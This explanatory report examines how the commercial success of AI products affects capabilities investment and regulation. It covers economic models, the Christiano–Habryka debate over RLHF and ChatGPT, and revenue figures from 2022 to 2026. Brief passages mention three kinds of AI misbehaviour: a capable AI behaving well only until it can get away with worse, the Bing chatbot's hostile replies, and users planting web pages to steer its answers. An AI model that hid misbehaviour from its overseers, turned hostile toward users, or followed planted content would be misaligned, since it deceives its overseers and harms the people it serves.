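# How the commercial success of AI products affects investment in AI capabilities and political support for regulation

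## How a product's success could change investment and regulation

When an artificial intelligence (AI) product such as a chatbot or coding assistant sells well, the effects can spread beyond the company that made it. The income and excitement may bring more investment in building more powerful AI systems, and the industry's growth may change how willing politicians and voters are to limit the technology. Both possibilities became pressing concerns after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and found a far larger audience than it had expected.

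The common view that commercial success speeds up AI development and weakens regulation is a reasonable first guess, but it combines several claims, and some of the same forces also push the other way. A rich company can pay for AI safety research, and people who use a technology every day have more reason to care about its faults.

### Terms

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, and it includes the computing power ("compute") that companies use for training and experiments. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, or to measure their dangers. Plenty of work serves both aims, so the published numbers depend on how a company classifies it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic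 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted compute that served both aims equally as capabilities work. Counting any of it as safety work would have given a higher figure.

AI companies need chips both to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. A popular product requires many chips for inference, so a company that doubles its chip purchases after a hit may only be keeping up with customer demand.

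Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI mostly means data centres and chips. The firm that spends the money is often different from the firm that sells the popular product. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, for instance, so strong sales of Claude can increase Amazon's capital expenditure.

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives its revenue for the first half of that year as $16.3 billion, based on the company's filing. Both numbers can be right, because a company growing this fast has a run rate far above the revenue it has already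 earned.

### From a product to more research

The most obvious way a product's success could increase investment is through revenue. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a "flywheel" in which compute makes better models possible, better models win customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. Her figures are consistent with this. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its compute rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts (a measure of the electrical power its data centres draw). But Friar also says that revenue tracked the compute available, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Because revenue and compute rose together, the figures don't show how much of the compute exists because the product sold.

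Customers do not pay for all investment in AI capabilities. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. That is far more than its sales could have produced, and most of it came from investors. For a company in this position, a successful product helps largely by giving investors evidence of demand. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* lists revenue, real-world feedback and "visibility into demand" as the gains from wider adoption, and the last may matter most to someone deciding whether to finance a data centre years before anybody uses it.

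A successful product also shows rivals that a market exists, so they don't have to pay to find out. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025) named Anthropic, the European company Mistral and the Chinese firms Baidu and Alibaba among the well-funded developers catching up after ChatGPT's success. Once several firms compete, each has to keep releasing models. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

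Commercial success has a less clear effect on capabilities research through hiring. It raises the value of a company's shares and the pay it can offer, which attracts researchers. If they come from another AI company, that company's loss partly offsets the gain. Total capabilities research increases only if new people enter the field or if researchers get more done at their new company, for example because they have more compute.

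The money from commercial success can also fund safety research. Friar, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, says that growth funds "research, infrastructure, and safety". According to the Indian Express's account of the Anthropic prospectus, safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. Both can be true. If a research budget grows tenfold while the share for safety falls from 10 percent to 5, spending on safety grows fivefold and spending on everything else grows more than tenfold. Whether the public should welcome this depends on whether safety work has to keep pace with capabilities or only has to reach some fixed amount.

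Customer demand may also favour safer models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety helps sell AI because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's summary of an interview he gave to Fortune (*Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The strength of this demand depends on who the customers are. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect businesses and governments to be the more cautious buyers. Consumers often cannot judge a product's risks, and some of the harm falls on other people. When a company uses its best models internally, there is no outside buyer, and Gertz and Kilcrease think governments will find the risks of such use hard to manage. Even careful business customers mostly pay for reliability in their own work, so a bank, for example, has little reason to pay for a study of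 whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

### From a product to politics

A bigger industry has more people and money to put into lobbying, and governments have more to lose if it struggles. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that an AI provider could become "too big to fail", so important that the government could no longer press it on security. Wide use also exposes harms that nobody saw in testing and gives voters their own reasons to support or oppose regulation. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work, for example, may dislike its maker and still oppose a law that makes the tool worse.

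Public worry alone does not produce laws. Gertz and Kilcrease cite a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but they point out that Americans have viewed social media companies negatively for years and little new regulation has followed.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for gaps like this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would save 100 million people one dollar each and cost ten firms $10 million each. The totals are equal, but no citizen will write a letter over a dollar, while every firm will hire a lobbyist. An interest group is an organised set of people or firms that can deliver votes, money or publicity to politicians. As the political economist Steven Callander paraphrases him, Olson advised predicting political outcomes from the weight of the interest groups on each side and not looking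 too much at opinion polls.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, builds on Olson to describe the regulation of any new industry as a race to pass good rules before the industry is strong enough to block them. A government can do this when the technology is old and stable, but nobody yet knows the best rules for a new one. Policymakers learn mainly by watching people use the technology. That use also makes the industry grow, and a larger industry is better able to stop policymakers from acting on what they have learned.

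Callander names four sources of an interest group's political power:

- numbers: how many votes lie within the industry and the firms that supply it or depend on it
- message: how sympathetic the public is
- money
- coverage: where the votes are, given the electoral system

A firm's sources of political influence, including its money, number of employees and geographic reach, grow with market success, though not in proportion to it. A software firm with a few thousand staff in one city lacks the influence of a large, widely spread workforce, however much it earns. Money is the easiest of these resources to convert into political influence. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. AI companies also spent on the 2026 elections.

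He adds that the first companies in the market are also the first to get involved in politics, where they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, so that the standards can't be used against them. If he is right, an early hit could increase spending on AI research while narrowing its range.

Callander outlines two remedies. The first is to separate market power from political power by giving AI regulation to an independent agency. In the United States, supermajority rules in Congress make it hard for an industry to get an agency's work overturned there. Lawmakers could create a new agency or clearly assign AI to an existing one, which would stop firms from seeking out the friendliest regulator. The second remedy is to shape the industry as it grows, for example by keeping its richest parts in separate firms from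 the parts with many jobs and a message the public likes. He hopes that firms in a divided industry would also lobby against each other and tell policymakers things they would otherwise keep quiet.

This illustration uses invented numbers because Callander gives none. An industry has size 1 in year 0 and doubles every year. Each year people use its product in proportion to its size, and the regulator knows enough to write a good law once cumulative use reaches 50.

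| Year | Industry size | Cumulative use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 |
| 6 | 64 | 127 |

The regulator is ready in year 5. If the industry can block laws once its size reaches 10, it can do so from year 4, and the law comes a year too late. If an independent agency raises the blocking size to 40, the industry does not reach it until year 6, so the law passes in year 5. But from year 4 the industry could also block the law that creates the agency, so the legislature would have to set the agency up by year 3, two years before anyone knows what rules it should write. Winter and Bullock similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so society cannot wait for the technology to arrive before starting.

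An agency might not raise the blocking size. Callander concedes that the industry might capture it, so that it comes to serve the firms it oversees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as one problem among several, and argues that a central regulator would make decisions that belong to ordinary politics. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also starts from Olson's argument that concentrated interests beat diffuse ones, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Callander's. He expects the biggest technology firms to shape any special AI law in their own favour, so he would rather leave the matter to courts applying general rules on harm, fraud and contract.

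Callander and Dickinson agree that successful firms gain power over the law. Callander fears they will use it to prevent regulation, while Dickinson fears they will use it to obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. So counting the laws passed after a commercial boom is of little use without checking whom they help.

The industry is sometimes more divided than the single bloc in the illustration above. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

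### How governments learn about harm

Callander's race depends on an assumption about learning that economists dispute. If regulators learn mostly by watching a popular product in use, banning or delaying the product would lose one benefit of its commercial success.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risk as time passes. In their model, the technology can spread to every sector of the economy and improves faster than the old one, but it may cause a disaster, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Society initially assigns a probability μ to a disaster coming. As long as none arrives, μ falls according to μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would occur if one is coming. In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and the expected wait for a disaster, if one is coming,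 is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is therefore to adopt slowly, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years in their simple calibration. It takes almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong and a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing the technology at different rates in different sectors, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

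The crucial assumption is that μ, the probability that AI is harmful, falls at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b, and if it is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If society can reverse adoption, then adopting fully at the start is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the expected benefit in the second period, when society keeps using AI only if the first period revealed no harm.

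Take b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 33 percent. With learning by doing, the limit rises to about 49 percent. (The general formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this payoff requires a plus, and so gives too high a limit.)

The result weakens when society cannot reverse adoption. An optimistic planner should then limit adoption somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a little early use to learn from. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but in Callander's account a government's ability to reverse adoption shrinks as the industry grows, so learning from use is safe only early on.

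In the invented industry, the effect of slowing growth depends on how regulators learn. Suppose a government slows growth from 100 percent a year to 50, and the industry can again block laws once it reaches size 10, which now happens in year 6. If regulators learn simply with time, they are ready in year 5, as before, and the law can pass. If they learn only from use, they are not ready until cumulative use reaches 50 in year 8, so the law is two years late instead of one. Slowing growth to 10 percent a year would let the law pass even if regulators learn only from use, but not until year 18.

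Both kinds of learning probably apply to AI. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into computers before any customer uses it. Gans's examples of what a laboratory would miss involve human behaviour, such as how students respond when AI can do their assignments. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave that possibility for future work.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds in one model. They prove that when a regulator cannot see a developer's knowledge and motives, the safest policy is to cap how far the technology may scale in each period and revise the cap as information comes in. They also prove that, of the equally safe policies, this is the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later. Callander examines whether the regulator would still be able to carry it out, which their model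 assumes.

### What would have happened anyway

These are all ways a successful product could affect investment and regulation. To measure a product's actual effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without its success. The difference is called the counterfactual effect. Suppose investment was 100 and growing by 20 a year, then reached 150 in the year after a hit product. If it would have reached 120 without the product's success, the product's effect was 30, not 50. Researchers can't observe the 120, so they have to estimate it.

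Investment and public opinion were already changing before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the underlying model before it released the chatbot as a research preview, so that work was funded before the product succeeded. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. Americans' distrust of technology companies began with earlier products, and Dickinson traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation back to the printing press, which suggests that some backlash would have come however well chatbots sold. Better models also attract both customers and investors, so investment that seems to result from sales may result from improvements in the models.

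If a rival would have released an equally popular chatbot six months later, then ChatGPT's success brought the AI boom forward by six months, and most of what followed would have happened anyway.

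## ChatGPT, 2022–2023: how much investment one product caused

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free on the web. OpenAI (2022) described it as a research preview that would help the company learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and offered contest prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. The announcement gave little sign that the product would set off an investment boom.

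Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was on sale before its launch. Software developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), since 2020. ChatGPT used a model from the later GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 two days before the launch, a GPT-3.5 model for developers that handled more complex instructions than its predecessors and wrote longer, better text.

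ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-003 mainly in its packaging. OpenAI had trained it on conversations, so users could ask follow-up questions or challenge an answer. Anyone with a web browser could use it for free, without programming. GPT-3 had taken two years to reach a million subscribers, according to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months.

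### What Microsoft, Google and investors did

In January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report that *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up the deal, but it did not create the deal. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's computers. The two companies were also discussing a further investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

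Google changed course more clearly. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, reacted to GPT-3 by urging his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT alarmed them into declaring a "code red". They then moved staff onto AI products, launched a rival chatbot called Bard in March 2023, and merged the company's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The Washington Post article *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* described the wider change among large technology companies.

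If Hao's account is right, it is unusually good evidence that ChatGPT caused Google's investment. Google already had a proposal to build a giant model and the people who could build it. In December 2022, its leaders learned that the public wanted such a model and that a competitor had one.

Share prices added to the pressure on Google. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply in February 2023 after an advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer. The fall is some evidence of how investors had begun to judge Google, but little evidence of the size of ChatGPT's effect, because the news that day was Google's mistake.

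Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, called the resulting competition "a race to the bottom" in which companies released products before anyone fully understood how people would use or misuse them. The physicist Max Tegmark told the German broadcaster DW that the heads of the AI companies understood the risks, but that none could pause alone without losing to competitors and angering shareholders.

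DW's *ChatGPT sparks AI investment bonanza* (2023) reports that investors put tens of billions of dollars into start-ups working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The Chinese company Alibaba rushed to release its own chatbot, and Elon Musk, who had repeatedly warned about AI, announced plans for another. Hao reports that Chinese investors became enthusiastic about funding very large models only after ChatGPT, once they had evidence that they could earn the money back.

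Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Deutsche Bank research cited by DW put worldwide corporate investment in AI at nearly $180 billion, up 150 percent since 2019 and nearly thirtyfold since 2013. The rise since 2019 works out to about 36 percent a year over three years, and another year at that rate would add about $65 billion even without ChatGPT. An extra $10 billion is too small to detect in a total that was already growing this fast.

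### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, also had a capable chatbot in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic says it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up the race in AI capabilities. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, when the race was already under way.

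Anthropic has an interest in people believing this story, but the timing is consistent with it. In early 2023, people who followed the field already described Claude as a rival to ChatGPT, though the public still could not use it.

If the account is right, at least one company besides OpenAI, Anthropic, had the means to make a popular chatbot. Anthropic declined to go first, so the state of the technology alone did not determine when the boom began. Releasing Claude earlier might have started the boom in mid-2022, but if Anthropic had offered it only to developers, it might have gone largely unnoticed, as text-davinci-003 did. Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all.

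*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He worried that Anthropic's plan was to do a lot of capabilities research so that it would "have a seat at the table" once AI became dangerous. Holding back one product does little for safety if the company keeps building better models.

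OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he lost the most sleep over the "hypothetical idea" that launching ChatGPT had already been "something really bad". The newsletter *AI #16* considered this worry misplaced, because founding OpenAI and choosing its general path seemed more likely to have been mistakes. It made an exception for the possibility that the launch was a mistake because it got everyone excited about AI.

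### How a safety method became part of the product

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came partly out of safety research. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers.

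In the usual version of the method, the reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the estimated chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. In the last stage, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher, then repeated the process several times.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) why a safety researcher would want this. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they liked. Writing down human values as a formula looked much harder. He expected simple versions of RLHF to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell whether an action is good and because a capable system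 might behave well only until it could get away with something worse. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to remove that objection first.

The first experiments, in 2017, used Atari games and simulated robots and succeeded with human feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. A team that Geoffrey Irving started in 2018 applied the method to language models and had its first result in 2019. Christiano then led the team as it refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Another group put it into production with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, and OpenAI reused InstructGPT's methods for ChatGPT.

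Safety was also one reason the models got larger. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models partly because the earlier ones were not smart enough for RLHF to work on them. Christiano regards this as the better argument against his own side. He thinks that if safety researchers did harm at OpenAI, it was by helping to train large language models, and that RLHF mattered much less.

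### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

Christiano published his essay on 25 January 2023 to answer colleagues who thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF was not yet important to anyone's revenue, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF for their own reasons by the time it became important. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or about four days over four years.

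In the comments under the essay, Habryka objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, which was odd if the method was bound to arrive.

OpenAI's releases in 2022 come close to an experiment on this point. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and model answers that reviewers had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added RLHF. ChatGPT also had RLHF, and people could use it on a free chat page.

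| | Paid access for developers | Chat for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Without RLHF | text-davinci-002 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot (if Habryka was right about its training) |
| With RLHF | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |

Text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement on text-davinci-002, according to head-to-head comparisons that Christiano had seen, and its release did not bring a rush of users. The rush came within days of ChatGPT's release. This supports Christiano's view that the chat format and easy access mattered most, but it does not show that RLHF was unnecessary, because a free chatbot without it might have failed. One person in the discussion had tried text-davinci-002 as a conversation partner and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

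Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users nicknamed Sydney, comes closest to the missing test. It came out in February 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Relying on that guess, Habryka called the chatbot "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

I don't put much weight on this case, because it rests on a guess about the training and Bing also differed in ways unrelated to RLHF. For example, it could search the web, and some users planted pages there to steer its answers. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, seemed to please people with prompting and imitation alone, although it may also have used RLHF.

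The Bing case shows that average test scores can miss how a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave. A company that offers a free chatbot to millions of strangers needs it to behave well even then, and RLHF may have helped more with that than with ordinary questions. OpenAI credited the method with large reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. RLHF therefore probably made it easier to launch ChatGPT and keep it online, while the format and the price attracted users.

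Michael Nielsen has since made a more general version of Habryka's complaint, arguing in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, however well-intentioned the researchers are.

### The $10 billion dispute

Habryka also estimated that ChatGPT as a whole led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He expected most of the increase to come from spending inside Google and across the wider industry, rather than from Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

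Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. He pointed out that many other things had also affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind these models. If each were credited as generously, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain. He asked Habryka how much AI investment there was in total, and how much it varied.

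Habryka's answer went as follows:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion in start-ups and the rest inside large companies.
- The total could easily differ by 50 percent between a good year and a bad one, which is $100–250 billion.
- About half of that variation depended on products taking off, which leaves $50–125 billion.
- To be worth $10 billion, ChatGPT had to account for between 8 percent (10/125) and 20 percent (10/50) of the product-related part.

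Since ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years, he thought this about right.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion on a base of $200–500 billion, which is 2 to 5 percent. He also withdrew part of his earlier objection, because the variances of the causes have to add up, not their effects. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. An independent cause worth $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so there could be a hundred such causes.

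Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2 percent for a year would add one week of progress (0.02 × 52) and an extra 5 percent would add 2.6 weeks. The true figure should be lower, because doubling spending less than doubles progress. Allowing for everything else, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

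Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks was more likely. Most AI investment goes into applications that do little to advance the technology, but he expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go much more directly into AGI, so he gave it three to five times the weight. That raises Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from the chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies, and from later investment that the first wave would attract.

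After this exchange, Habryka quoted a Reuters story on a report by the bank UBS. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and about 13 million visitors a day, more than twice as many as in December. Its analysts could not recall a faster start for a consumer internet app. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's effect by half, which would make it $15 billion.

They also disagreed about politics. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and he expected regulation to become much harder once Microsoft and Google were both committed. Another participant answered that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't, which is what Dickinson fears. He added that a run of startling products might frighten the public into supporting limits.

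### Testing the assumptions

Other estimates are fairly close to Habryka's total and don't change ChatGPT's share much. Deutsche Bank reported nearly $180 billion, just below the bottom of his range, and $10 billion is between 5 and 6 percent of that. One participant in the discussion under Christiano's essay found Habryka's figures for the large companies implausible. At salaries of $300,000 plus twice that in equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people, and the big companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 each. He guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to about 7 percent.

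The choice of what to count matters more. A broad total includes self-driving cars, advertising software and medical imaging, few of which help anyone train a better language model. Frontier developers received much less money, so $10 billion was an enormous sum for them. DW put all the money that OpenAI had raised by April 2023 at $11 billion. Habryka tried to allow for this with his multiplier of three to five, but said he was very unsure of it.

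Christiano's strongest point was about timing. He thought ChatGPT had its effect because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that this gap "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT could have brought investment forward by about fifteen weeks at most.

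This limit is less comforting than it sounds, because fifteen weeks is close to the top of Habryka's range. It also depends on GPT-4 being as easy to use as ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, but for most of that year nobody turned it into a popular chatbot. Anthropic kept Claude private, and Google had its own large models but its leaders were in no hurry. Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his case. The public's misjudgment had already lasted a long time and could have lasted well beyond March 2023 if each company had kept selling its models to developers.

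It is better to ask, as Christiano suggested, how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. The table below shows this for a hypothetical industry whose investment doubles every year. If a product moves the whole growth curve a few weeks earlier, it is responsible for the same percentage of investment every year, but a growing number of dollars.

| Investment arrives earlier by | Share of each year's investment due to the product | In a $200 billion year | Two years later ($800 billion) |
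|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.6% | $5 billion | $21 billion |
| 4 weeks | 5.2% | $10 billion | $42 billion |
| 8 weeks | 10% | $20 billion | $81 billion |
| 16 weeks | 19% | $38 billion | $154 billion |

Habryka's $10 billion corresponds to about four weeks here, the top of Christiano's range. So the two were closer than they sounded.

The table also helps interpret the investment figures since 2023, which are far larger than Habryka's original estimate of $10 billion. ChatGPT would need to be responsible for only 8 percent of the $132 billion that Anthropic held in mid-2026 to exceed that estimate. His number was almost certainly too low as a forecast of dollars over several years.

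But most of those dollars would probably have arrived anyway, somewhat later. By 2026 investors could see much better models and customers paying large sums for them, and the spending on data centres after 2023 had causes of its own. The total could be large whether ChatGPT brought investment forward by four weeks or by forty, so we can't use it to work out when investors would have moved without ChatGPT. The history of 2022 is better evidence, and based on it I think investment would more likely have been delayed by several months than by a few weeks.

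The effect on AI progress would be smaller, because progress also depends on ideas and chips, and extra money doesn't speed those up proportionally. Christiano also argued that a delay would partly undo itself, since if people underestimate AI for longer, they spend less at first and then catch up quickly. He preferred that the first dangerous systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because the lower figure leaves more room for a sudden jump in spending. He also expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind.

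One participant objected that if somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, then Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner" matters, and that it is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. That is fair, but causing harm sooner matters too. Anyone who discounts ChatGPT's effect on the race because a rival would have followed should discount the benefits of early RLHF research just as much.

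### Whether products slowed research

Fletcher and Khan suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed progress towards AGI. A product with 100 million users brings regulators, lawsuits, reputational risk and a lot of administration that a research laboratory doesn't face. They think OpenAI's later decisions about its models, such as testing whether they help with biological and nuclear weapons and checking users' ages, are at least partly responses to these pressures. In their view, building a sustainable consumer business and building AGI have different requirements and are largely incompatible.

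Only part of the money from a commercially successful AI product goes to research on the next model. Some of it pays for engineers who make the chatbot pleasant and lawful, and for chips that run inference rather than training.

However, the growth in OpenAI's compute weakens this as an argument about the total amount of research. By Friar's figures, that compute grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025. Even if research's share had fallen from 80 percent to 30 percent (invented figures, chosen to favour Fletcher and Khan), research compute would still have more than tripled. It would have shrunk only if research's share had fallen by a factor of more than nine.

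Fletcher and Khan have a better case about variety. They want AGI to combine many kinds of intelligence, adapt to unfamiliar conditions and stay accountable to the public, not just to be a stronger chatbot. They argue that commercial success concentrated money on a few similar designs that were easy to sell. Work with slower returns lost out, including open collaboration between laboratories and a safety team that OpenAI set up in 2023 and dissolved within a year. Callander's point about technical standards leads to the same conclusion, since companies that enter a market late have reasons to copy the first ones.

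This could have delayed AGI only if one of the neglected approaches would have been faster than scaling up language models. Fletcher and Khan think that an open, collaborative effort probably would have been, but they infer this from the histories of the companies and present many of the steps in their argument as hypotheses. The neglected approaches also had little money before ChatGPT. Some of them might have been better ideas, but it is hard to see who would have funded them on the scale that investors funded chatbots.

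## Chatbot and coding revenue and the data centre build-out, 2024–2026

The companies and investors that rushed into AI in early 2023 were betting on sales that had barely begun. OpenAI took in about $28 million in all of 2022, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. By the autumn of 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of roughly $131 billion a year. Sums this large make it possible to trace how sales lead to contracts for computing power, then to data centres, and finally to research.

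ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and from businesses that use its models. Anthropic's growth came largely from businesses that use Claude to write software. Its main coding product, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. A programmer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads the code, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. One task can require many calls to the model, and most customers pay for what they use, so Anthropic can earn far more from a programmer who delegates more work, even if it gains no new users. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, usage fees made up 79 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest.

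You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Claude Code was already nine months old, so the better model probably contributed more to its sales than the product's format did. Earlier capabilities research therefore contributed to those sales.

### Run-rate revenue

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in run-rate revenue during 2026. The table combines estimates from You and Bye, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* with the latest figure from Anthropic's prospectus.

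| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| March to April | $30 billion | about $25 billion |
| End of July to August | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| September to October | $81 billion | almost $50 billion |

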